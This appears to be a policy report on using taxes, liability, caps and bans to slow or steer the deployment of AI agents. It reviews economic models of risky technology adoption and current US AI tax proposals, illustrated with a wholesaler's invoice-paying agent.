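Firms expect to supervise agents less closely as they gain experience. In Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), 61% of the leaders surveyed expected most of their agents to be generally autonomous within four years, with people overseeing them. A delay in deployment would help if firms used it to prepare for this change. In a survey that Fortune (2025) covered, 44% of organizations were already prioritizing training in how to oversee agents.

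Delaying the deployment of agents also keeps people doing the work that teaches them to recognize mistakes. In the model by Catalini and colleagues, experience comes from hands-on work and simulated practice, and fades without them. If the hours spent on both fell by half, experience would eventually fall by half and the cost of checking agents' work would double, a much larger increase than a 30% labor tax would cause. A tax on agents would postpone that loss for as long as clerks kept their jobs. Once firms switched to agents, they would have to pay people to practice, and payroll tax would apply to those hours as well.

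## Models of how fast a risky technology should be adopted

Postponing the use of AI agents doesn't by itself make firms supervise them better, but it could reduce harm if people learn about the dangers in the meantime. Economists have built several models of this idea and reached different conclusions about how fast adoption should be, mainly because they make different assumptions about how people learn.

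### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, divide the economy into many sectors. Each starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may also cause a disaster at some unknown date. If it does, every sector using the new technology suffers harm in proportion to its productivity. Some sectors can then go back to the old technology, but others cannot, and the harm to them is permanent. For example, schools may be unable to get rid of language models even after finding that they damage students' learning.

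At the start, nobody knows whether the danger exists, and each year without a disaster lowers the chance that it does. Suppose people put that chance at 20%, and a real danger would take 20 years on average to cause a disaster. After 20 years without a disaster the chance is 8.4%, and after 40 it is 3.3%.

When the new technology suits every sector equally well, society should switch a sector if

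N − O > p × a × s × [O ÷ (r − g) + (h − 1) × N ÷ (r − G)]

N and O are this year's output with the new and old technology, so the left side is the immediate gain. On the right, p is the chance that the danger exists, a is the yearly chance that it appears if it exists, and s is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The brackets contain a stuck sector's loss, which is the old technology's output from then on plus any harm in excess of the new technology's output. h is the harm as a multiple of the new technology's output, r is the discount rate, and g and G are the growth rates of the old and new technology.

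In the paper's numerical example, the two technologies start out equally productive. The old one grows 2% a year and the new one 2.6%, the discount rate is 4%, and half of the sectors can't switch back. After 20 years, the new technology produces about $113 for every $100 from the old one, so switching gains a sector $13 a year. If a disaster would do harm worth three times the sector's output, being stuck with the new technology after one would lose the sector about $21,100 in present value. The chance of that happening in the coming year is 0.21%, so the expected loss is $44 and the sector should wait. After 40 years, the gain has grown to $27 and the expected loss has fallen to $19, so the sector should already have switched.

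Adoption should therefore be gradual and start in the safest sectors. In the example, it also speeds up over time as people become fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

### Why faster progress can call for slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman's most surprising result is that society may need to adopt a technology more slowly if the technology improves faster. The table applies their condition to three kinds of sector and two growth rates, and shows how many years each sector should wait if no disaster occurs.

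| Harm in a disaster, as a multiple of output | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 years | 9 years |
| 3 | 35 years | 48 years |
| 5 | 43 years | 59 years |

Faster growth increases the gain from switching, so the safest sectors should switch sooner. It also makes potential harm grow faster, which matters more than the gain in the dangerous sectors. At a 4% discount rate, permanent harm that starts at $1 a year has a present value of $71 if it grows 2.6% a year, and $500 if it grows 3.8%.

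The finding that faster progress justifies a longer wait depends heavily on the numbers used. With a discount rate of 5%, the most dangerous sectors should switch after about 32 years if the technology grows 3.8% a year and after about 36 if it grows 2.6%, so faster progress shortens the wait. Acemoglu and Lensman also show that faster progress always makes the optimal adoption faster if the harm is a fixed amount instead of growing with productivity. In the published version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) state the finding for harm that is large and proportional to productivity.

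Another reason the waits are long is that the model assumes the new technology starts with no advantage. If it were twice as productive from the beginning and its productivity grew 2.6% a year, about a quarter of sectors should switch at once and the most dangerous after 23 years. An agent that does a $60,000 clerk's work for $3,000 is closer to this case. The 20% chance of danger is also a guess, based on doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. The model gives a good reason to begin with the safest uses, but it can't be used to determine how many years the others should wait.

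### Firms that bear only part of the harm

Firms face the same choice but count only the harm they would bear themselves. In one version of the example, a disaster in the most dangerous sector does harm worth five times its output, and the firm bears harm worth 2.2 times its output. At the lower growth rate, the firm switches after about 31 years, but society would want it to wait 43.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how businesses adopt AI, finds that rapid progress can make it sensible for firms to run small trials now and put off large commitments. Waiting protects a firm from being stuck with an outdated system, but this motive gives it no reason to consider harm to anyone else.

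A tax can make up the difference. For each sector, the best yearly tax on using the new technology is

p × a × s × (h − k) × N ÷ (r − G)

where k is the harm that the firm bears, again as a multiple of output. In year 20 of the example, on $113 of output, the tax is zero in the safest sector, where the firm bears all the harm. It is about $22 where the harm is three times output and $47 where it is five times. The tax then falls, because people lose their fear of a disaster faster than the potential harm grows.

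Few governments could estimate the harm in every sector, so a single tax rate would be simpler. But whatever the rate, the firms that bear the least harm switch to the new technology first. A uniform tax can reach the best outcome only if those firms are also in the safest sectors. Social media may not meet this condition, since Acemoglu and Lensman note that AI-made disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. A uniform tax high enough to hold back a platform would also hold back safer firms that bear more of the harm they cause.

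In that case a temporary ban may work better. It makes the most dangerous sectors wait until a set date and lets the rest choose freely. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that if firms in every sector bear only part of the harm, some ban of this kind is better than no regulation. Combining it with a uniform tax generally does better than either policy alone. If the most harmful sectors would switch first and the safest last, the best uniform tax stops every sector from switching until a certain date and then lets them all switch at once, which a ban could do just as well.

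### Learning only through use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. They chose this assumption partly for simplicity and acknowledge that early use might speed up learning. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) shows that the conclusions depend heavily on the assumption about learning. In his model, a regulator discovers harm only if people use AI, and wider use makes the discovery more likely.

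Suppose AI produces $10 of benefit per user in each of two periods. If it turns out to be harmful, it also does $50 of damage per user in each period. The regulator values benefits and damage in the second period at 90% of those in the first. If the chance of harm is 22%, the expected damage is $11 per user, so a regulator who could learn nothing would not allow AI. But if everyone uses it in the first period, the regulator learns for certain whether it is harmful. The expected loss in that period is $1 per user, while the second period brings a 78% chance of gaining $10, worth about $7 after discounting. Full adoption is therefore worthwhile, provided that people can stop using AI if it proves harmful.

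The next table gives the best level of first-period adoption, calculated from Gans's model with these numbers.

| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning through use, reversible | Learning through use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| 22% | None | 100% | 44% |
| 40% | None | None | None |

If adoption can't be reversed, the possibility of learning about the danger makes an optimistic regulator more cautious and a moderately pessimistic one less cautious. Both should allow enough use to learn how dangerous the technology is while keeping some users unexposed.

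Gans calls the learning in Acemoglu and Lensman's model "lab learning", meaning that people can discover a technology's harms even if nobody uses it in the market. Lab learning gives no reason to speed up adoption. It also gives no reason to delay if adoption is reversible, because the regulator can withdraw a technology that turns out to be harmful.

AI agents probably involve both kinds of learning. Before any customer uses its agent, a software company can test whether the agent pays forged invoices, but it can't test how criminals will change their methods once thousands of firms rely on the agent. Gans similarly argues that laboratory tests suit products such as drugs and building materials, which behave much the same after they go on sale. The tests are less informative when people change their behavior in response to AI, as students may when it can write their essays.

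People learn about a technology's risks during a delay only if someone does the research. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models a leading AI company that has to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a limit without delaying so long that it loses its lead over a rival. In the scenario, which relies on the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, the risk from the final AI system would be 57 times the limit without further safety research. The company has to halve the risk almost six times, which takes at least 17 of the 30 months available if it puts all its computing power into safety. If the research is half as productive as assumed, it takes 34 months and the company misses its deadline. Gan points out that nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

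Stopping all use of agents would therefore reveal little about faults that appear only in use. Letting a limited number of firms use agents would reveal some of those faults while most firms could still avoid them. This would work well for a fault that the annual audit finds in one firm's payments, but less well for a danger that arises only when most firms use the same agent.

### Disagreement about the danger

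A tax on harm works badly if the company paying it thinks harm is unlikely. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies a developer that is more optimistic than the regulator and whose beliefs the regulator can't observe.

Suppose a developer would earn $10 million by releasing an AI system. The regulator expects the system to do $15 million of harm to other people, while the developer expects $5 million. If the government promises to charge for whatever harm occurs, the developer expects a bill of $5 million and releases the system. The government could prevent the release by charging $15 million in advance.

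The regulator may want a few thousand people to use the system before it decides whether to release it to everyone else. It is harder to get a trial of the right size with a tax, because if every developer pays the same tax per user, the most optimistic ones will run larger trials than the others. The regulator can't set a different tax for each developer, because they would all pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. A cap on the number of users gives every developer in the model the same trial, whatever it believes. The regulator then looks at the results and either approves the system or withdraws it. Guerreiro and his co-authors prove that this policy achieves the best outcome in their model, which a single tax rate generally can't.

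The cap also works if harm could exceed what the developer can pay. But the trial is useful only if the regulator can act on the results. If release is irreversible, the best policy is to approve or forbid the system at the start. The paper cites Project Glasswing, a restricted release of the Claude Mythos model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, as a real example of a trial.

*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) finds that liability often does better than restrictions. In his model, two competing technologies might each be harmful, and people learn about the harm only by using them. Banning one gives up its benefits before anyone knows whether the ban was necessary. Liability lets firms weigh the benefits against the harm they expect to pay for. But firms and regulators in his model start with the same estimate of the risk. Guerreiro and colleagues also find that charging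 for actual harm works when everyone agrees about the risk and developers can pay. So the case for caps is strongest where firms are overconfident or a mistake would bankrupt them.

### When a limit works better than a tax

Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) works out when a government should set a price and when it should set an amount. If the government knew everything, the two would be equivalent, because a tax could always produce the same amount as a limit. In practice it doesn't know how firms will respond, so a tax fixes what they pay but leaves the amount uncertain, while a limit fixes the amount.

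Suppose each AI agent in an industry does $40 of harm a day to other people. The regulator expects the 60th agent to be worth $40 a day to the firm that uses it, and each further agent to be worth $1 less than the one before. But the true value of every agent may be $20 a day higher or lower than expected. With a tax of $40 a day on each agent, firms use 80 agents if the value is higher and 40 if it is lower. Both numbers are right, since the tax leads firms to use an agent only if it is worth at least the harm it does. A limit of 60 agents is too strict if the value is higher than expected and too loose if it is lower.

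Now suppose each additional agent does $4 more harm than the one before, with the 60th still doing $40. This could happen if banks can reverse a few forged payments a day but not thousands. The right number of agents is then 64 if their value is high and 56 if it is low. A limit of 60 is close to both, while the tax still leads to 80 or 40.

| | Daily loss with a $40 tax | Daily loss with a limit of 60 agents |
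|---|---|---|
| Each agent does the same harm | $0 | $200 |
| Harm rises steeply with the number of agents | $640 | $40 |

Applied to a harmful activity, Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a tax over a limit is

v × (P − H) ÷ (2 × P²)

where v is the variance of the regulator's error about the value to firms, P is how quickly that value falls with each further agent, and H is how quickly the harm rises. In the example v is 400 and P is 1. The tax is better by $200 when H is 0, and the limit is better by $600 when H is 4. More uncertainty increases the advantage of whichever policy is better. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, found that the same comparison can guide each government when several of them regulate pollution that crosses their borders.

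For a mistake that affects one supplier, such as an overdue payment, total harm probably rises in proportion to the number of agents, which favors a tax or liability. Weitzman also found that a tax has a greater advantage when many firms differ, because it leaves the activity to the firms that value it most. The case for a limit is stronger if many copies of an agent could fail at once and overwhelm the banks or insurers that normally handle such failures. Rapidly falling AI prices also make it hard to predict how many agents firms will use at a given tax rate. None of these papers estimates how steeply the harm from agents rises, so policymakers can't yet use Weitzman's formula to choose between a tax and a limit.

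### No tax up to a hard limit

Weitzman compared a tax with a fixed quantity, but regulators may also worry about what firms will learn later and not disclose. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) look for the policy with the best worst-case result across everything a firm might learn. They arrive at a fixed fee for developing a risky technology, with no tax on further development up to a hard limit.

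The zero tax keeps the firm responsive to what it learns. In the model, the firm always wants to develop the technology further than the regulator does, so any news bad enough to make the firm stop would also make the regulator want it to stop. A tax that rises with development can lead the firm to stop even when continuing would be better for society.

The hard limit stops a firm that is optimistic enough to continue when society would prefer it to stop, however sure the firm is that the technology is safe. Suppose that each further unit of a safe technology brings $10 to the firm and to society. If the technology is dangerous, the firm loses $10 per unit and society loses $40. The firm continues if it is more than 50% sure that the technology is safe, but society would want it to be 80% sure. A tax of $6 per unit would raise the firm's threshold to 80%. But if society loses $200 per unit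 once a dangerous technology is widespread, it would want the firm to be 95% sure. A firm that is 85% sure would still continue under the $6 tax, and society would lose an expected $21.50 per unit.

In *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), people learn about a technology both by using it and by waiting. Some side effects appear only after enough use and enough time. The best worst-case policy in this model is a cap on how far use can grow in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. Among the policies with this worst-case guarantee, it is the only one that a regulator would never have reason to abandon later. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend changing the cap as the regulator learns because a permanent cap would waste the benefits of a technology that proved safe, and a regulator that knew how firms learn could do better with a more precise tax. The model assumes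 that firms can't reverse their use of the technology and that the regulator can enforce the cap.

A speed limit on adoption slows the spread of a technology, whereas a constant tax only postpones it. If the number of firms using an agent would otherwise double every three months, a speed limit could allow it to double only once a year, giving regulators more time to find a fault before most firms are using the agent.

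### Tax neutrality and risk pricing

Closing the tax gap between labor and capital is a different policy from taxing risk. Tax neutrality means taxes don't affect a firm's choice between a person and a machine. Risk pricing makes a firm pay for the harm it might do to others. A Pigouvian tax is one way to do this, and its size doesn't depend on the tax gap. Acemoglu and Lensman's formula for the best tax includes the chance of a disaster, the difficulty of switching back and the harm to others, but not payroll tax or depreciation rules.

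For the wholesaler's invoice agent, the charge that would offset the payroll tax is much smaller than the expected harm to others. To offset the employer's payroll tax on a $60,000 clerk, the government would have to charge the wholesaler $4,590 a year for using the agent. In the illustrative model of review hours, an unchecked agent has a 20% chance each week of causing a $20,000 loss, half of which falls on suppliers and customers. Their expected loss over 50 weeks is $100,000. With 19 hours of review a week, the weekly chance falls to 3% and their expected loss falls to $15,000.

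| Agent | Charge that offsets the employer's payroll tax | Charge equal to the expected harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Pays invoices, no review | $4,590 | $100,000 |
| Pays invoices, 19 hours of review a week | $4,590 | $15,000 |
| Drafts product descriptions for a person to edit | $4,590 | Close to zero |

The neutral charge is far too low for the first agent and too high for the third. It also gives the wholesaler no reason to pay for review, whereas the charge for harm does, because it falls by $85,000 when review begins. If the government instead closed the gap by abolishing payroll tax, review would cost a little less, but the wholesaler still wouldn't pay for the harm to its suppliers.

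A neutral tax would also discourage firms from using agents that save little money, rather than agents that are dangerous. It might stop a firm from replacing a clerk with a harmless agent that costs about as much as the clerk, but the firm would still replace the clerk with a $3,000 agent, however dangerous it was. The models of excessive automation support taxing tasks where machines save little, but those tasks are not necessarily the dangerous ones.

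The two policies sometimes require opposite changes. A British bank that can't reclaim VAT pays more tax on a rented agent than on an employee whose salary equals the agent's pre-VAT fee. Tax neutrality would make the agent cheaper, even if it could move customers' money without anyone checking.

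## Tax proposals as tools for safer deployment

None of the main AI tax proposals in Congress would base its tax rate on how dangerous an AI agent is or how closely people supervise it. Their sponsors mostly want to raise money for displaced workers or for communities near data centers. The taxes could still make deployment safer if they changed deployers' choices, discouraged risky uses more than safe ones, left firms willing to pay for safety checks, and were hard to avoid.

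*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) catalogs options for policymakers, 15 of which apply to data centers, chips or data. The only way taxes like these can influence a wholesaler that rents an invoice agent is by raising the agent's fee. The table estimates how much four proposals in Congress could add to a $100,000 fee if suppliers passed on the whole tax.

| Proposal | Sponsor and stage | Most it would add to a $100,000 fee |
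|---|---|---|
| 3% tax on AI revenue, or 2% on the value of tokens if that is more | Rep. Greg Casar, House bill, August 2026 | $3,000 |
| No expensing for AI data centers | Sen. Mark Warner, Senate bill, July 2026 | $1,000 |
| Tax on data centers' receipts, assuming a 4% rate | Sen. Ron Wyden, white paper, August 2026 | $2,400 |
| 1 cent per kilowatt-hour of data center electricity | Rep. Andrea Salinas, House bill, August 2026 | $600 |

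The figures for expensing and receipts are based on Anthropic's recent costs, including its computing spending, which was 59% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Under the electricity tax, a one-gigawatt data center running at full power all year would owe about $88 million, or 1% of its yearly cost in Epoch AI's model.

The four taxes together would add about $7,000, slightly less than the employer's payroll tax on a $100,000 employee. They would add about $210 a year to the cost of the $3,000 invoice agent, which gives the wholesaler no reason to keep a $60,000 clerk.

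Congress has not passed any of these proposals. Its current term ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

### Taxes on data centers

Warner's bill would stop companies from expensing equipment in a data center that devotes at least 20% of its use to AI. According to the official description in U.S. Congress' *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (2026), the bill would also require operators to report their electricity and water use.

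Data centers with a Gold or Platinum rating from LEED, a certification for environmentally efficient buildings, could still expense their equipment. The extra cost would therefore apply to a closely supervised agent in an ordinary building but not to an unsupervised agent in an efficient one.

Lautz and colleagues, of the Tax Foundation, estimate that the bill would raise $29.9 billion from 2027 through 2036 and shrink the economy by less than 0.05% in the long run. Their revenue estimate falls to $18.2 billion after accounting for the smaller economy. They assume that the bill would affect $65 billion of investment in 2027, and other assumptions give totals from $17.5 billion to about $47 billion.

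Those assumptions may be too low. In *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), the Senate Finance Committee's Democratic staff expect the largest cloud companies to spend roughly $700 billion on data centers in 2026 alone. Some of that money pays for buildings and some may go abroad, but the bill could still affect far more than $65 billion of equipment. If so, it would raise more revenue and discourage more investment than the Tax Foundation expects.

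The staff's white paper also proposes ending expensing for new data centers and taxing operators' gross receipts at a "low single-digit rate." Because this tax would apply to all revenue, it would take a larger share of profit from operators with lower margins. At a 4% rate, an operator with $100 million in revenue would owe $4 million, which is 40% of its profit if it made $10 million and twice its profit if it made $2 million.

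A company could avoid a tax on receipts by running its own AI service in its own data center, since it would make no sale. For the largest operators and customers, the staff would therefore calculate a minimum taxable amount from the data center's costs plus a markup. If a data center cost $1 billion a year to run and the markup were 10%, the company would owe tax on at least $1.1 billion.

The white paper exempts small corporate IT departments that serve only their own company's employees. A bank could therefore run agents, supervised or not, on a few of its own servers without paying the tax. The staff left open how to treat foreign data centers that serve American customers, and planned to publish draft legislation in the fall of 2026.

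Salinas's electricity tax would apply to data centers with more than one megawatt of power capacity. Leddy reports that Salinas expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year for purposes such as affordable housing and hazardous waste cleanup. Virginia's lawmakers went further than Congress in June 2026, when they sent the governor a budget with the country's first electricity tax on data centers, according to Koklanaris (2026), in *Virginia Budget Keeps Data Center Break But Adds Energy Tax*.

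Taxes on data centers' electricity use suit the problems that the centers cause for their neighbors, because a utility can measure how much electricity each one uses. They are a poor way to target dangerous agents. The same building may run one agent that sends money to strangers and another that only drafts product descriptions, and the tax would apply to the electricity used by both.

### Representative Casar's token tax

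Casar's bill would tax AI services when companies sell them, which puts the tax closer to the deployer. According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), a large AI company would pay either 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of revenue from AI services, whichever is higher, while unemployment is 5% or less. Both rates would rise with unemployment.

The revenue tax is larger unless the list price of the tokens is more than one and a half times what customers pay for them. That could happen at a company that sells cheap subscriptions. Suppose subscribers pay $1 billion and use tokens with a list price of $3 billion. The revenue tax would be $30 million and the token tax $60 million, so the company would owe $60 million.

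Neither rate would slow deployment much. Even if the tax added 3% to the full cost of an agent, it would delay the switch by about four days where that cost falls 13-fold a year, and about seven weeks where it falls 20% a year.

The rates depend on an unemployment measure called U-4, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*. U-4 counts the officially unemployed and people who have stopped looking for work because they don't think they can find any. It rises in any recession, so the tax could go up even when AI didn't cause the layoffs. The tax would not go up if AI agents at thousands of firms started paying forged invoices but nobody lost a job.

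The bill has a special rule for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A firm that uses one to reduce its workforce costs would pay the tax itself, according to Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). This closes a gap, but it requires the tax office to work out why the firm uses the model. A bank that installs an agent and dismisses 20 clerks has clearly reduced its workforce costs. A growing bank might install the same agent to avoid hiring 20 clerks, and a new bank might never have had any, but all three could leave the agent equally unsupervised.

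In *Tax AI, Create Jobs*, Casar says the tax is meant to slow job losses and pay for a jobs program. All the revenue would go to a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration, which would make grants for jobs in fields such as child care and construction. None of it would pay for inspecting AI systems. Casar introduced the bill on August 6, 2026, and the House sent it to two committees (U.S. Congress, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, 2026).

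### Designing and auditing a token tax

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a different kind of token tax. They want AI researchers to study it as a way to protect tax revenue and living standards if AI replaces many workers. The government would add a percentage to the price of tokens. Only AI companies above a certain revenue would pay, and the tax could wait until AI was transforming the economy.

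They would tax only final consumption, not one business's sales to another, because taxes on business purchases build up with each sale. Suppose an AI company sells $100 of tokens to a software firm, which uses them in an agent that it sells to the wholesaler for $200. A 10% tax on both sales would raise $30, or 15% of the agent's price, while a company that made both the model and the agent would pay only $20. Michel makes the same objection to taxes on computing.

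Exempting businesses solves this problem but also exempts most deployers. The wholesaler would pay nothing on its invoice agent, while a family would pay tax on an agent that books its holidays. With the exemption, a token tax can raise revenue efficiently, but it no longer discourages firms from using agents.

Irwin and colleagues propose a three-stage audit to stop AI companies from under-reporting their tokens. First, the cloud company that runs the model compares the reported number with its own logs. If that fails, the government charges for the average number of tokens such a model uses, much as Norway has used standard prices to tax oil. As a last resort, outside auditors inspect how the model produces its answers.

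The first stage is difficult because an AI company can divide the same text into more or fewer tokens, or secretly run a cheaper model than its customers paid for. Many models also write out reasoning that neither the customer nor the auditor sees. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has solved these problems or worked out reliable averages, so a tax today would need the third stage, which AI companies would probably resist to protect their trade secrets. Some companies own both the cloud and the model, so they would be checking their own reports.

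A simpler tax, set as a percentage of the customer's bill, avoids much of this work. The tax office can compare the seller's records with the buyer's, as it does for sales tax, without counting tokens. Counting matters for a tax with a fixed charge per token, or for one like Casar's that puts a value on tokens that customers don't pay for individually.

Firms that run open-weight models on their own servers have no bill to compare and no cloud company keeping logs. For them, Irwin and colleagues suggest research on an international register of advanced AI chips and on hardware that can report how its owner uses it. Such a register might do more for safety than the tax, because regulators could use it to find large private deployments. The register would probably miss a wholesaler whose agent runs on one ordinary server.

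### Taxes on computing, robots and company shares

Simon Johnson, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, supports a compute tax (a tax on computing power) mainly for its effect on speed. In a remark to *The Wall Street Journal* that Michel quotes, he called it "a sensible policy lever to consider in order to slow down automation," and his stated concern there was automation rather than accidents.

A compute tax could apply to chips, to training new models or to all use of data centers. A tax on training would do little about agents that firms can already rent. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, point out that it would also discourage the training that makes models better, and would raise less revenue as training became more efficient. Irwin and colleagues give a similar example for models in use. If a company halves the computing it needs to generate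 the same text, its compute tax also halves, even though the text replaces just as much human work.

The best safety argument for a compute tax is that it directly discourages companies from developing dangerous, powerful new models, since some harm may be impossible to undo once a model is released. But a tax on all training also raises the cost of making a model more reliable, and a rich company can pay the tax and release a dangerous model anyway.

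The economist Brian Albrecht accepts in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* that a compute tax would slow automation, but thinks it is bad policy. Bayesian Investor's reply, *Compute Tax* (2026), concedes that the tax would do significant economic damage, but defends it as an emergency source of revenue if other taxes were already near their limit and the government faced a debt crisis.

Robot taxes focus on the worker rather than the computer. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, proposed taxing both robots and AI tokens in an August 2026 essay. Pringle (2026) reports in *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans* that he wants to slow the move away from human labor "a little" and pay for retraining, while sparing uses that make medicine and education cheaper.

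Senator Bernie Sanders has also urged a robot tax. His 2025 paper, *The Big Tech Oligarchs War Against Workers*, uses "automation" for technology that does repetitive or mechanical tasks, such as factory robots, and "AI" for systems that do complex tasks normally requiring human reasoning. A tax on robots alone would miss an AI agent that handles invoices, while a tax on both automation and AI would also cover ordinary machines that pose no new danger.

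Sanders's bill of June 2026 instead proposes a one-time 50% tax on large AI companies, paid in shares to a public fund. The Senate referred it to the Finance Committee on June 18, according to *S 4825* (2026), a record from the bill-tracking service FastDemocracy. Because companies would pay only once, the tax would not keep raising the cost of using an agent.

Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill cites industry support for a public fund as a way to help ensure that companies develop AI safely. Public shareholders might press a company to be more careful. But the fund would earn more if the company sold more agents, so the fund's managers could have mixed feelings about slowing deployment.

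### Cheaper workers and better-trained reviewers

A payroll tax cut would make human review cheaper, which no tax on AI does. It would also be easy to run, since employers already report wages. But it would be expensive, because payroll taxes supply about a quarter of all federal, state and local revenue, according to the Tax Foundation. Most of the money would go to employers and workers with no connection to AI, and the cut would be the same for reviewers of dangerous agents as for reviewers of harmless ones.

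Tax breaks for training could be cheaper and could help reviewers learn to spot an agent's mistakes. Firms can already deduct most of the cost of training employees for their current jobs in the year they pay it, so offering an immediate deduction for this training would change little. A House bill by Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler goes further, with a credit for 30% of the cost of AI training, up to $2,500 per employee a year.

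The credit would be worth less than it appears. PolicyRisk's *AI Workforce Training Act* explains that a firm could not take another credit or deduction for the same spending. If this rule also bars the ordinary deduction, a corporation that spends $1,000 on training would get a $300 credit but lose a $210 tax saving, so it would gain only $90.

The training Osmonbekov describes covers fields such as machine learning, prompt writing and AI ethics. A course in reviewing an agent's payments might qualify for the credit, but so would one that taught staff to automate more of their work. To improve oversight, Congress could limit the credit to training in finding and correcting AI mistakes, and perhaps require employees to pass a test in which they find planted errors.

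### Moving abroad, helpful uses and growth

Companies might respond to a US tax by moving their data centers. In *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, writing for the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), Ostertag (2026) argues that a compute tax would send investment abroad without slowing AI worldwide. She points to new data centers in Brazil and Mexico and the ambitions of the United Arab Emirates. Lautz and colleagues raise the same objection to the Warner and Wyden proposals.

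This is a strong objection to taxing computing in one country, but a weaker one to ending expensing. US law already denies bonus depreciation for equipment that a company uses mainly abroad, so a company couldn't get the deduction back by moving its servers, though another country might offer a better tax break. Scott Lincicome of Cato, who also warns about data centers going overseas, expects companies to build them in the United States even without subsidies, according to Leddy.

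The location of a provider's servers matters much less for a tax on sales to American customers. If a wholesaler in Ohio rents an agent, the provider can owe the tax whether its servers are in Virginia or Brazil. Irwin and colleagues see this as a main advantage of a token tax, especially for countries that use AI but have no large AI companies.

Smaller countries face a different obstacle, the risk of trade retaliation. When European governments introduced taxes on digital services, the United States threatened tariffs because many of the affected companies were American. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries adopt token taxes as a group, which would make them harder to punish one at a time. American states could also lose the option of taxing tokens. In July 2025 the American Legislative Exchange Council, an organization of state legislators and businesses, adopted model legislation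 to forbid state taxes that put AI at a disadvantage, according to the Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Taxing Bias* (2025).

Broad taxes also raise the cost of valuable work. Ostertag's examples include drug development, weather forecasting and fraud detection. Fraud detection matters for safety because it could catch the forged invoices that fool an agent. A tax office could exempt useful purposes, as Gates proposes, but it would have to know what each customer did with its tokens, and firms would have good reason to exaggerate how useful their work is.

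The likely cost to the economy depends on the size of the tax. The Tax Foundation estimates that the Warner bill would reduce long-run output by less than 0.05%. A tax high enough to slow many firms down would cost more, particularly if it kept them from using agents that do the work for a twentieth of the price. In Brookings' *Future tax policy*, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood compare a compute tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution.

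Gates argues that a society made much richer by AI could afford "a little inefficiency" to keep people in work. In 2017, Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, called Gates's earlier robot tax proposal "protectionism against progress". They disagree mainly about how much a job is worth beyond what it produces, which has little bearing on whether the tax would make agents safer.

Gordon and Patel identify a conflict in all these taxes between slowing AI and raising money. A tax that makes firms use much less AI raises little revenue. A government that wanted to slow deployment could accept that, but one that relied on the money for a jobs program would have a reason to keep the tax low and AI use high.

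### Linking taxes to safety

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, by Juliette Faivre and Sarah Cen of Carnegie Mellon University, makes the clearest argument for using taxes to make AI safer. They give three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harmful activity, to help the people it harms and to pay for regulators. The harms they consider include cyberattacks, catastrophic accidents, lost jobs and expensive electricity.

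Some argue that a government should choose the tax to fit the harm. An electricity tax suits the strain on a local power grid, because the strain grows with the electricity used. A tax on large profits can raise money from the companies that gain most from powerful models, but it applies equally to safe and dangerous ones. For catastrophic risk, people who hold this view consider any estimate of the expected harm speculative, which makes it hard to set a rate. They also think that some harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, shouldn't have a price, because a firm could treat paying the tax as permission to cause them.

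One of their suggestions is to lower the tax for systems that do well on safety tests. Suppose the government charged 10% on agent fees but exempted any firm that passed an audit. The wholesaler would save $300 a year on its $3,000 agent, so it would not pay $5,000 for an audit. A firm that spent $1 million on AI to draft advertisements would save $100,000, so it would pay for one. The exemption would encourage audits where firms spend the most on AI, which may not be where AI is most dangerous.

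A charge on unchecked actions would target the risk more directly. If the wholesaler's agent paid suppliers $20 million a year and nobody checked the payments, a 0.1% charge would come to $20,000. Hiring someone to review them for ten hours a week would cost $16,148 a year, including payroll tax. If that was enough time to check every payment, the wholesaler would hire a reviewer. It would owe nothing on an agent that only drafted product descriptions. The tax office could find the payments in the wholesaler's ordinary accounts.

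The charge would work only if reviewers did real checks, but they can click "approve" without reading, as most testers did when Claude Code asked to run a dangerous command. The government could instead require each firm to catch a certain share of planted errors, and let it use people, software or both. Faivre and Cen warn that firms may learn to pass a test without reducing the underlying risk, so regulators would have to keep changing the planted errors.

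Defining AI would be less of a problem for a charge on unchecked payments than for most others, because the charge could apply to any software that sends money by itself, whether or not it counts as AI. Faivre and Cen show how quickly a definition becomes complicated. A tax on AI developers, for example, has to cover or exclude companies that adapt someone else's model, and firms near any size limit will rearrange their business to stay below it. Faivre and Cen suggest taxing something easy to observe, or relying on firms' own marketing, so that a company would pay tax on anything it sells as an "AI product".

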